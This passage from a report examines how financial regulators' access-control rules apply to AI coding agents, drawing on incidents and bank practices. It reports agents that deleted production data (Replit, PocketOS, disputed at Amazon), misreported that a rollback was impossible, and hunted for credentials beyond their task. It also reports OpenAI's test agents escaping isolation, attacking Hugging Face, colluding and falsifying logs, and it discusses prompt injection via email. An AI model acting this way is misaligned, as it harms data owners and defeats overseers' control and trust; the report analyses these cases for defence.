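| An agent | Another agent | None | No, although the rule is about access for staff |

The last row contains a loophole. MAS wants banks to grant staff access so that "no one person" can perform a sensitive function. If only agents hold the credentials, no person can perform it, so a bank could claim to comply even though nobody had checked the release. That reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the guidelines.

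A second agent may still be useful. When two people create a cryptographic key together, neither can secretly keep a copy, because the other is watching. An agent controlled by a separate security team could give some of that protection against a dishonest developer, as long as the developer cannot change its instructions. It would protect less well against mistakes if both agents run on the same model.

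The most defensible approach is to count people and treat any agent as a tool of the person who directs it. A bank can also build the joint form of "never alone" into its release system by requiring both the agent's token and a confirmation from someone who did not direct the agent for each release. This is more practical than having a person watch an agent issue hundreds of commands, most of which only read files or run tests.

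Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, asked why a firm would give an agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). He was talking about clients' money, but the question applies to release tokens too. His comparison implies that an agent should be restricted at least as tightly as an experienced employee, but it doesn't show that an agent can replace a colleague as the second party, because a portfolio manager can lose a job or a license for approving something carelessly and an agent cannot.

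MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what additional guidance for agentic AI would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

### The AI guidelines, from draft to final text

MAS proposed its AI guidelines on November 13, 2025, and took comments until the end of January 2026. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), the draft covered all financial institutions and had four parts: oversight, risk management systems and policies, controls over the AI life cycle, and the skills and capacity to use AI. The life-cycle controls included human oversight and change management.

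Under the draft, a bank would keep an inventory of the AI it uses and assess how material the risk of each use is, based on the possible impact, the complexity of the AI and how heavily the bank relies on it. As with the OCC's risk factors, the release token would raise the payments agent's rating. The bank should therefore repeat the assessment whenever it widens an agent's permissions, even if the underlying model has not changed.

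An inventory helps with access control only if it is linked to the bank's list of accounts, so that whoever reviews permissions can find accounts whose agents no longer exist.

MAS issued the final guidelines on October 7, 2026. They apply to every form of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The clearest change is the timetable. The draft gave firms 12 months to comply with everything. Under the final text, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from October 7, 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability from October 7, 2028.

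This order suits agents with production credentials poorly, because the controls most relevant to a release, human oversight and change management, come in the second phase. A bank could have governance in place for its payments agent in 2027 and still be working out how people oversee the agent's actions. The 2021 guidelines limit the effect of this delay, because they already cover software changes and don't exempt those that agents make.

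The final guidelines also hold firms accountable for AI in their services even if a third party developed or runs it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. The UK's PRA took the same position on outsourcing in the TSB case.

### The MindForge handbook and the work on agents that followed

On March 20, 2026, MAS published the AI Risk Management Toolkit from Project MindForge, a group it brought together to work on AI risk. The toolkit is the work of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and others. Its main part is an *AI Risk Management Operationalisation Handbook*, which gives practical guidance on putting a risk framework into effect. A supplement adds case studies from participating firms. The toolkit covers traditional and generative AI as well as "emerging agentic AI technologies", according to Rahmat Lim &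 Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

Four days later, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI in banking, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* notes.

MAS treated the toolkit as a starting point for agents. Its chief fintech officer, Kenneth Gay, described the BuildFin.ai program as the basis for the next phase of work with the industry, according to TechNode Global. In July, Lim (2026) reported in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* on a framework from that program called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means the period while the agent is working. SAFR covers how a firm authorizes an agent's actions, when human oversight begins and what the firm records about consequential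 decisions, according to Fintech News Singapore.

These are the right subjects for a release token. A bank could apply them to the payments fix as follows:

- **Authorization:** the release system checks each request to install a package against the ticket and the recorded approvals, so the agent's general permission to work on payments code is not enough.
- **Human oversight:** a person must step in if an installation fails, if the package changes files outside the ticket, or if the agent asks for a permission it doesn't have.
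- **Records:** the log shows the ticket, the package's fingerprint, the version of the model and the person who approved the release.

Checks made while the agent is working fill a gap that testing leaves, because a program outside the agent's control can examine each sensitive command as the agent issues it.

The uses of SAFR that Family Wealth Report describes carry less risk than a software release. In one, agents review documents and prepare structured assessments for compliance staff, within narrow task boundaries. In another, they draft client material within approved content limits, which gives relationship managers more time for clients. A mistake in either can do harm, but a person can usually read a draft before it has any effect. A faulty release starts to affect customers as soon as the agent installs it, so a bank can't assume that boundaries suitable for drafting are enough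 for production.

### Singapore's general framework for agents

Singapore's digital-sector regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary and applies to all sectors, but it is more specific about agents' identity than the 2021 bank guidelines.

Under the framework, each agent should have its own identity, which the organization links to a supervising agent, a human user or a department for accountability. The organization should record whether the agent is acting independently or on someone's behalf. An agent should get only the tools and data its task requires, and users should not be able to give it more permissions than they have themselves. According to the framework, existing identity systems have trouble with agents that serve several users with different permissions or create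 other agents.

The limit on which permissions users can pass to an agent works especially well at a bank that already segregates duties, because it separates the agents in the same way as the employees. In the payments fix, the developer has no production credential to give an agent. The release engineer can give an agent one but cannot edit code, so an agent acting for the engineer could not edit code either. The bank loses this separation if it lets both employees use one agent that keeps the permissions of each.

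The framework also recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. But it has no equivalent of "never alone", so the approver can be the person who gave the agent its task. A company that followed only the framework would know which agent released a change and who was accountable for it, but might not have a second person involved in the release. The 2021 guidelines call for a second person but give less guidance on identifying the agent. A bank could use both, adopting the framework's identity rules without waiting for MAS.

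MAS also plans a common "know your agent" protocol to let financial firms check the identity and authority of customers' AI agents. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers in November not to share their financial logins with agents because safeguards were still too weak, according to *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026). The same reasoning counts against letting a coding agent use a developer's login.

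In May, Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would make the government turn the voluntary framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The digital ministry's reply described the framework as guidance for organizations (MDDI, 2026). In October, the government said that existing guidelines apply to the risks of agentic AI and that it was reviewing safeguards (Tan, 2026).

### Should firms help to write their own guidance?

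MAS has good practical reasons to work with the industry. Banks know how their release systems work and which controls engineers will try to avoid. Their case studies can show other firms how to apply a general principle, which a supervisor's text seldom does. The industry can also work quickly. The MindForge handbook came out more than six months before the final guidelines it was meant to support, and a working group can revise a handbook more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

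The objection to an industry handbook is that the firms writing it have a financial interest in what counts as good practice. Keeping a second engineer on duty for every release is expensive, so a consortium of firms that would have to pay for one has little reason to recommend it. Once a handbook exists, a bank can defend a weak control by pointing out that its peers have the same one. Customers would bear part of the harm from a failed release, but they do not have the same role in writing the guidance.

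MAS said respondents to its consultation expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. They included trade associations such as ASIFMA (2026), for securities firms in Asia, and the Investment Company Institute (2026), for fund managers. Their support is weak evidence that the approach is safe, since firms usually prefer flexible rules. MAS then gave firms a year longer than it had proposed to introduce life-cycle controls. This could be a concession, or the controls may take longer to build than an inventory.

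MAS limits the problem by keeping control of the guidelines and leaving the handbook to the industry. This works as long as examiners judge a bank by the guidelines, not by how closely it follows the handbook. With AI agents, the arrangement will be harder to maintain, because MAS is inviting firms to help shape later versions of SAFR while it prepares to ask them what further guidance they want. A second agent costs far less than a second engineer, so firms will have a direct financial interest in any further guidance on the "never alone" principle.

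## Coding agents that damaged live systems

Most of the rules described so far predate coding agents, so failures at companies outside banking are a useful test of the rules. At Replit and PocketOS, coding agents deleted live data using access that a company had set up. Amazon and the press disagree about whether an agent caused an outage there. In the fourth case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems using access that nobody had granted.

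### Replit: one database for tests and real data

Replit sells a platform where people build and run apps by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people in the business software industry. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

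Lemkin had not knowingly given the agent a production credential. At that time, a Replit app used a single database for development and live data, so an agent that could edit test records could also delete real ones, which SaaStr had not expected.

Lemkin had also told the agent to observe a freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent kept the same permissions during it.

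Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. SaaStr adds that the agent could not read Replit's own documentation on backups. A bank's staff could lose hours if they relied on an agent to tell them how to undo its mistake.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The agent said it had panicked when a query returned nothing, but its account is weak evidence because it was also wrong about the rollback.

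Within days Replit announced that it would give each app separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and sees live data only in a read-only copy. But if the agent removes a column from the development database, Replit removes it from production too when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them. The user is often the person who directed the agent, and in that case the approval adds human review but does not segregate duties.

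### Amazon: a disputed outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a mid-December outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was user error. The table compares the newspaper's account, as GeekWire summarizes it, with Amazon's statements to the public and reporters.

| Point | Financial Times, citing unnamed sources | Amazon |
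| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer used a role with broader permissions than expected |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What stopped working | A system that customers use | Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or by hand |
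| A second outage | AI tools were involved in another one | It happened elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS |

The affected region was in mainland China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Amazon said no customer had asked about the interruption. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

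Both accounts can be true. Kiro probably acted through the engineer's role, which gave it more access than anyone had intended, and then chose a drastic repair. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before each action by default. It is unclear whether the engineers had turned that setting off or had approved the deletion.

Amazon is right that the role would have let a person do the same damage, but an engineer would probably have tried a smaller repair before deleting a service that customers were using. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the role. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so their account is hard to check.

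After the outage, Amazon required peer review for production access, which is a form of segregation of duties. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access.

Amazon later disputed reports that AI-written code had caused outages on its retail site. It acknowledged that in one of those incidents, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Narrower permissions for the tool would not have helped, because a person carried out the advice. A second reviewer might have caught the mistake.

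### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, a commercial tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

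The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential did not match. According to a summary on Bubbles, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant to add and remove custom web addresses, but it could also delete production volumes. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

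PocketOS's customers lost access to reservations and other records. Railway later told Business Insider it had recovered the data, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, said the command had gone through an old entry point to its systems, which Railway has since patched.

Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's design and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it", while Railway pointed to the old entry point. PocketOS also contributed, because a powerful token was in a file the agent could read. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry describes the token as broadly scoped. Most of the published detail comes from Crane, though Railway's statements support the basic account.

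### Which controls would have worked

| Incident | Would have stopped the action | Would only have limited the damage | Would have made no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Separate development and production databases | A rollback procedure that Lemkin could follow without the agent's help | A freeze that existed only in the agent's instructions |
| Amazon | A narrower role, and probably a second person's approval | A tested rollback | Multi-factor login, because the engineer was entitled to log in |
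| PocketOS | A token that worked only for web addresses | Backups stored apart from the data | Code review, because the agent sent its command straight to Railway |

Access control rules do best in this test. Article 8 of the EU standard, which separates development from production, would have stopped the deletion at Replit. New York's section 500.7 limits a privileged account to what the user's job requires, which would have ruled out Amazon's overly broad role. The same duty would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because managing web addresses doesn't require the power to delete a database. Like the firewall role at Capital One, the account could do far more than its purpose required.

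The PocketOS incident is the hardest of the three for a bank to guard against, because a review of the agent's own account might have found nothing wrong. A bank that follows the OCC's framework and rates an agent by the permissions the bank meant to grant can overlook stray credentials like the PocketOS token. A privileged access management system, which New York requires at large firms, could have kept the token out of the file.

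Segregation of duties would have helped only if the agent could not change the live system without approval. Lemkin had told Replit's agent not to proceed without his approval, but it did. At PocketOS, a rule that two developers must review all code would not have covered the deletion, which involved no new code. Singapore's "never alone" principle fits these cases better because it applies to the use of administrative accounts. If Railway had required a second person to confirm before a production volume was deleted, the agent could not have deleted it alone.

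Human approval is also more reliable for these actions than for most code. A reviewer may need an hour to find an error in a payments fix, but can see at once that a command will delete the live database. Reviewers may also skip ordinary code. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, in which 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. A bank seldom needs to delete a live database, so the approvals would take little time.

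Change management would mostly have limited the damage at Replit and PocketOS. It could have prevented the deletions only if the systems had enforced it, because neither agent sent its command through a release procedure. A bank with an excellent test plan for its next release could have lost its data the same way. Recovery depends on where the backups are, and the command that deleted PocketOS's data also deleted the backups stored with it.

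In at least two of the cases, the agent caused the damage while trying to get past an obstacle. Replit's agent saw an empty query result, and PocketOS's agent had a credential that did not match. Kiro had also hit a problem while working alone, according to the employees' accounts in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. A bank should therefore test what its agent does when a task fails, for example by giving it an expired credential on a test system and leaving a second credential where the agent could find it.

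These cases cannot show how often agents do such damage or how often a control prevents it. The public learned of them because a customer complained or employees talked to a newspaper. If a release system blocks an agent's command and nothing breaks, people have little reason to report it.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published findings on August 26.

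OpenAI had given the agents little access. According to OpenAI (2026), each worked in an isolated virtual machine with no direct internet connection and could connect only to an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI also intended the agents to be isolated from one another.

The agents reached the internet and took administrator control of the package service. From July 10 they used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, then got into Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, fully controlled at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud services. By July 19 they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

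METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI first said the agents were after solutions to the test, but its August account supports METR's explanation and adds that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

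METR did not investigate how the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though it said they were often unreliable. OpenAI paid METR no fee but let it use OpenAI's models for free. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had an impossible task and kept looking for a way to pass. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. At PocketOS, an agent also responded to an obstacle by looking for more access, though on a far smaller scale.

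Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused some training. It also isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

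OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage of the package service, and the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents were online again. Knight Capital made a similar mistake in 2011, when it fixed one fault without asking whether its other systems could fail in the same way.

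### When agents gain access nobody granted

In the first three incidents, an access review could have found the dangerous permission. Replit had put test and live data in one database, an Amazon engineer had an overly broad role, and PocketOS's token could delete production volumes. A review of OpenAI's agents would have found a short, sensible list of permissions, because each agent was allowed to do little besides install packages. Least privilege restricts what an organization grants, and it works only if the agent can't exploit a flaw in the software that enforces it.

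However, the package service had internet access, so the agents' narrow permission connected them to a system with wider access. A bank that lists the systems an agent can reach should also list what those systems can reach. If its coding agent can use a build server that can contact production, a flaw in that server could give the agent a route to live payments.

Segregation of duties also failed. It is supposed to keep a dishonest insider from acting without an accomplice, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. One agent recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board, and the first agent treated that as authorization.

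This is the most direct evidence so far against letting a second agent approve a payments fix. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data, but a bank could not have known in advance which ones would. The evidence is limited because these agents worked under reduced safeguards, and many had a reason to cooperate because they were stuck on similar tasks. An approving agent with a different model, separate instructions and no task of its own might be stricter.

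Change management would have made no difference to the intrusion, because the agents did not submit changes for approval. But it is a useful parallel for how an organization restarts a system after a fault. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

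The incident also makes an agent's own record less reliable as an audit trail. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. A bank should therefore keep its main log in the systems that receive the agent's commands, deny the agent permission to write to that log, and compare it with the agent's own record.

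Monitoring might have prevented most of the harm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and control software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Both figures come from tests OpenAI ran itself after the event, and it had used hindsight to improve its monitors. They still suggest that an ordinary coding agent at a bank is much less likely to behave this way than the agents in the test.

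A bank could also be attacked, as Hugging Face was, by agents that it never deployed and whose permissions it cannot set. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. The bank's access controls on its own accounts still matter against such agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with 14 exposed credentials that could change data, so a bank can make an attack harder by finding and cancelling any credentials that its staff or suppliers have left in public.

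## How financial firms give agents access

Several banks now run agents on their own systems, and some have publicly described what those agents can access. Most of this evidence comes from announcements in which a bank or one of its suppliers describes its own controls. Reuters has gathered accounts from unnamed people in the industry. The only audit findings are for an unnamed lender's system, reported by the people who built it.

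### BNY's "digital employees"

BNY, which clears most US Treasury bills, has used what it calls digital employees since 2025. According to Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, each one combines several agents and has its own login, an employee number and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud services and AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in a favourable account.

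BNY started with two types of digital employee, one that finds and patches security flaws in code and one that validates payment instructions. *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (Wall Street Journal, June 2025) reported that each type could run as a few dozen copies, each confined to one team. The bank's technology chief said this kept any digital employee from having broad access to information across the company. According to HR Grapevine (2025), the code-repair type works on its own to find a flaw, write the patch and submit it to a manager for approval.

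The EU's rule on identity and Singapore's framework for agents both point towards giving an agent a separate login and a named supervisor. If each copy of the agent is also confined to one team, an attacker who took over a copy through prompt injection would get that team's information, not the whole bank's.

Dividing access by team restricts what an agent can see more than what it can do. A copy of the agent on the payments team could have access to very few of the bank's systems and still be able to change the software that moves money. How dangerous it is depends on whether its login lets it install a patch or only submit one.

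A manager's approval might not segregate duties either, if the manager also assigned the repair and is the only person who reads the patch. BNY could meet the standard in the FFIEC handbooks by sending each patch through ordinary code review after the manager approves it.

### What BNY has changed since 2025

BNY had dozens of digital employees in June 2025, according to Allwork.Space's *New York Bank Adds AI “Digital Employees”* (2025), and more than 100 by October. Picker and Shah's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026) reports 134 in February, and American Banker's *BNY CEO says AI is a jobs creator, not a destroyer* puts the number at about 140 on March 31, 2026. Growth had so far slowed by spring, although Microsoft wrote in May that BNY planned to add more.

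These counts exclude the agents that engineers and other staff build on BNY's internal AI platform, which *AI In the Next Phase* treats separately from digital employees. American Banker reports that AI wrote more than 40 percent of BNY's code in the first quarter of 2026. Most of that code probably came from developers using AI tools under their own logins, because only one of the two original types of digital employee writes patches. If so, digital employees, the agents BNY identifies most carefully, produced a small part of its AI-written code.

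By October 2025 the digital employees also had email addresses, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). One of them now reads clients' emails about late payments, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply, which a human manager reviews before it goes out. Anyone who can email that agent could therefore plant instructions in the text it reads. The manager may catch a strange reply, but would have more trouble noticing that a planted instruction had made the agent look up another client's records. Limiting the agent's access to the records of the client who wrote would prevent this without relying on the manager.

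BNY has given at least one agent a very narrow job. Its first digital employee for payments reads the address on a cross-border payment, uses a mapping service to work out which country a place such as "York" is in, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Microsoft reports that validation now takes less than 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes. If that time includes the review, the reviewer has only seconds for each payment, which may be enough to check a country code but would not be enough to check a software patch.

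Reviewers at first sent back some correct responses, which Microsoft attributes to old habits. The team responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining". A bank should be careful about how it coaches and retrains reviewers, because returned work is one of the few signs that they are reading what they approve.

BNY supervisors monitor a dashboard that shows how much work a digital employee has processed, how long it took, which transactions it missed and how often reviewers approved the results. An agent could do well on all of these performance measures while opening files it did not need, so BNY would have to monitor access separately to detect this.

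Before BNY deploys a new agent, the agent has to pass sixteen steps of review boards, compliance checks and model risk evaluations. These steps don't cover each change the agent makes after deployment. BNY's talent department is also developing a "Digital Employee Agency" to decide when to use an agent instead of an employee or contractor for a task, and eventually to retire agents when a better version is available. A formal retirement process would give BNY a set time to close an agent's account.

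BNY may also change the models behind its agents. In April 2026 it was testing new ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The bank has reason to repeat at least part of the sixteen-step review whenever it replaces a digital employee's model. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, sits on OpenAI's board (Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026)), which gives him an interest in the technology's success beyond the bank's own.

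Picker and Shah report that one manager, Rachel Lewis, oversees nine digital employees as well as thousands of people. A manager in that position cannot read everything nine agents produce, so other reviewers or software must do most of the checking. The supervisor named on an agent's record is accountable for the agent but may not have checked its work.

### Why JPMorganChase rejects the employee comparison

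Almazora (2026) reports in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that large US banks use agents in trading, treasury and wealth management. In July 2026, JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, sent the Financial Stability Board a letter on how the bank thinks firms should control agents. The Board is an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The letter, *Response to Consultation*, covers agents in general and does not single out coding agents.

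The bank advises firms not to think of agents as "synthetic employees". It agrees that each agent may need its own identifier and a human owner, as at BNY, but wants firms to focus on using these to trace each action and hold someone accountable. A manager who thinks of an agent as a digital engineer may give it the permissions that engineers usually get, when starting from the task may show that it needs far fewer.

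JPMorganChase also thinks it is a mistake to treat an agent as an ordinary machine account, because the agent chooses its own tools and actions. Besides identifying the account that is logging in, the bank's systems therefore have to determine what action the agent may take, in what circumstances, on whose authority and with what evidence.

The letter describes three identities an agent might have, and each would work differently in the payments fix. An agent with an independent identity has its own permissions, such as editing a draft copy of the payments code. An agent that represents a developer acts on the developer's authority and should not be able to do more than the developer can. An agent that is a privileged part of the bank's systems might hold the release token, and it needs the tightest limits of the three.

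For agents that have more autonomy or pose more risk, JPMorganChase wants firms to check actions as they happen, because testing beforehand cannot cover everything an agent might do. The check should not assume that the agent, its user, the documents it has read or any other agent can be trusted. Firms should also decide in advance which actions to prohibit and which require a person's approval or "dual authorization". The letter does not define dual authorization, so it leaves open whether a second agent could provide it.

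The bank also suggests looking at how often reviewers approve, change or reject an agent's work, which can reveal rubber-stamping. If a reviewer approved 500 patches in a month and rejected none, the bank could slip in a faulty patch to see whether the reviewer catches it. Another suggestion is to assess how an agent behaves when it cannot finish a task, which is when the agents at Replit and PocketOS did their damage. The assessment would include whether the agent keeps retrying and makes matters worse.

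None of this shows what JPMorganChase's own agents can access today. The bank writes that it is building this framework now to support more advanced future agents, and it words most of its advice as steps firms "should consider". In June 2025 it was still deciding what system access to give AI tools with specific roles, according to Allwork.Space. The bank also admits in the letter that many of these practices are "nascent" and that firms do not apply them uniformly. That admission is useful evidence, but it also supports the bank's own request that the Board offer illustrative practices instead of fixed technical requirements.

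### An identity-check system at an unnamed lender

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a system they helped deploy for a US consumer credit product. It checks who applicants are before the lender gives them credit, a process known as "know your customer". One agent coordinates the others, which verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, look up the lender's rules on bank payments and decide whether an applicant needs extra checks. The coordinating agent then recommends passing the applicant, rejecting them or referring the case to a person.

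The agents needed credentials to use these tools. The lender's identity system had procedures for giving employees the access that went with their jobs, but none for limiting a credential to one agent's task. Staff therefore used production machine accounts, which had far more permissions than any single task required, although nobody had decided that the agents should have such broad access.

Access reviews found permissions on these accounts that no job justified. No agent had misused them, but the lender still had a control failure on its record because it could not show that agents were unable to go beyond their tasks. Unlike Capital One, the lender found the problem before an intruder did, which suggests that an ordinary access review can work for agents if reviewers require a reason for each permission.

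The lender's auditors also could not reliably trace decisions through its logs. US law requires a lender that turns someone down to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. An auditor would start with the applicant's case number and look for the documents and policies behind the decision. The logs recorded each time an agent used a tool but did not include the case number.

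The team fixed this by making every tool require the case number and record it. Internal audit could then reconstruct the full chain of tool use for any case. But the team had to change and retest every existing tool, and building in the requirement from the start would have taken less work.

Guda and colleagues derived five rules from this experience. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, applies the rules to the payments fix.

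| Rule | At the lender | In the payments fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every significant action carries the same case number | Each tool call and decision records the application's number | Each command the agent sends records the ticket's number |
| An agent can use only the tools its role and task allow | The agent cannot call a tool that an identity check does not need | The agent cannot install packages while it is writing code |
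| An agent follows only the current, approved policy | The lender checks the policy's version each time an agent retrieves it | The release system uses today's list of approvers |
| No raw documents or personal data reach the AI model | Software extracts the necessary fields and removes or replaces personal details | The agent tests with payments whose names and account numbers are replaced |
| The case number alone is enough to reconstruct the decision | An auditor can find the tools, policy and factors behind a rejection | An examiner can find the code, tests and approvals behind a release |

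The paper turns these rules into an automatic check. The system numbers the events in each case in order, so a missing event leaves a gap. Before the system records a decision, a program checks the events against all five rules. If something is missing or wrong, the case goes to a person. Guda and colleagues prove that the program reports a case as complete if and only if the case satisfies all five rules.

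The proof holds only if every tool use goes through the controlled route, every model use leaves a record, and nobody can alter the log. The paper identifies tools that bypass the controlled route as the main practical danger. PocketOS's agent did something similar when it sent a command straight to the hosting company. The result also follows closely from the design, since one step of the program checks whether the rules hold.

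More importantly, the program checks whether an agent stayed within its allowed tools, but not whether the lender allowed too many. If someone had copied the original machine accounts' permissions into the list of allowed tools, every case could have passed. The lender still needs an access review to catch excessive permissions.

Guda and colleagues also argue that least privilege lets a system handle more cases. In their formula, T ≤ min(Rⱼ/dⱼ), T is the rate at which the system can process cases, Rⱼ is the rate at which outside service j accepts requests, and dⱼ is the number of requests to that service each case requires. If a credit bureau accepts 1,000 requests an hour and each case requires two, the system can process at most 500 cases an hour. An agent with unnecessary tools may make unnecessary requests and lower that limit. The argument is only partly convincing, because an agent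 can also send too many requests to a service it is allowed to use, so a bank would also need to cap requests.

### What the lender automated, and what went wrong

Before it used agents, the lender handled about 100 cases a day with a mix of automatic rules and manual work, and a typical case took two or three days. The agents resolved about four in five cases the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week, so some of those applicants may have waited longer than they would have before.

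The four-in-five figure excludes the roughly one in nine applicants who could not use the system because they lacked either a working phone number or a working email address. The lender required both for login security. With these applicants included, the agents resolved about seven in ten applications. No person checked those decisions before they took effect, so the limits on the agents' permissions mattered more than they would have if the agents had only drafted recommendations.

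The most serious failure the paper reports came from a delayed policy update, not an attacker. The lender's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with credit scores above a certain level, but the agents kept applying the old policy because no one had yet approved the new one for their use. Customers went through unnecessary checks until internal audit noticed the problem, which neither the agents nor the system's monitoring had flagged.

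Human approval is meant to block bad changes, but here it also delayed a good one. The same could happen with software if an agent's fix for duplicate payments waits two days for a reviewer. The paper suggests that while a new policy awaits approval, the system should send the affected cases to people instead of applying the old policy. A bank could similarly hold suspicious payments for manual review until someone approves the fix.

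One passage in the paper describes the approval step as part of the remedy for the failure, but others describe it as the cause. Readers cannot resolve this discrepancy because the lender's operational and audit records are confidential. The software published with the paper runs on made-up data and is not the system the lender used.

The evidence therefore amounts to one deployment at an unnamed lender, described afterwards by people who worked on it. They do not say how many accounts were overly broad or how many cases there were in total. They report failures that embarrassed their own project, which makes their description more believable than a success story would be. The deployment is good evidence that agents can end up with excessive permissions simply because a firm's identity system has no suitable category for them, but it cannot show how often this happens. The agents in this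 deployment checked identities and did not release software.

### The tightening of November 2026

*Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls* (Reuters, November 23, 2026) reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were restricting their own agents. Reuters attributes the restrictions to the escape of OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face, after which several banks set up internal teams to examine their systems. Some of the reported measures are based on more unnamed sources than others.

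| What banks are doing | Sources |
| --- | --- |
| Limiting what internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems, and improving detection of harmful activity | Four |
| Separating agents more firmly from other technology and bringing them into existing identity and access programs | Two |
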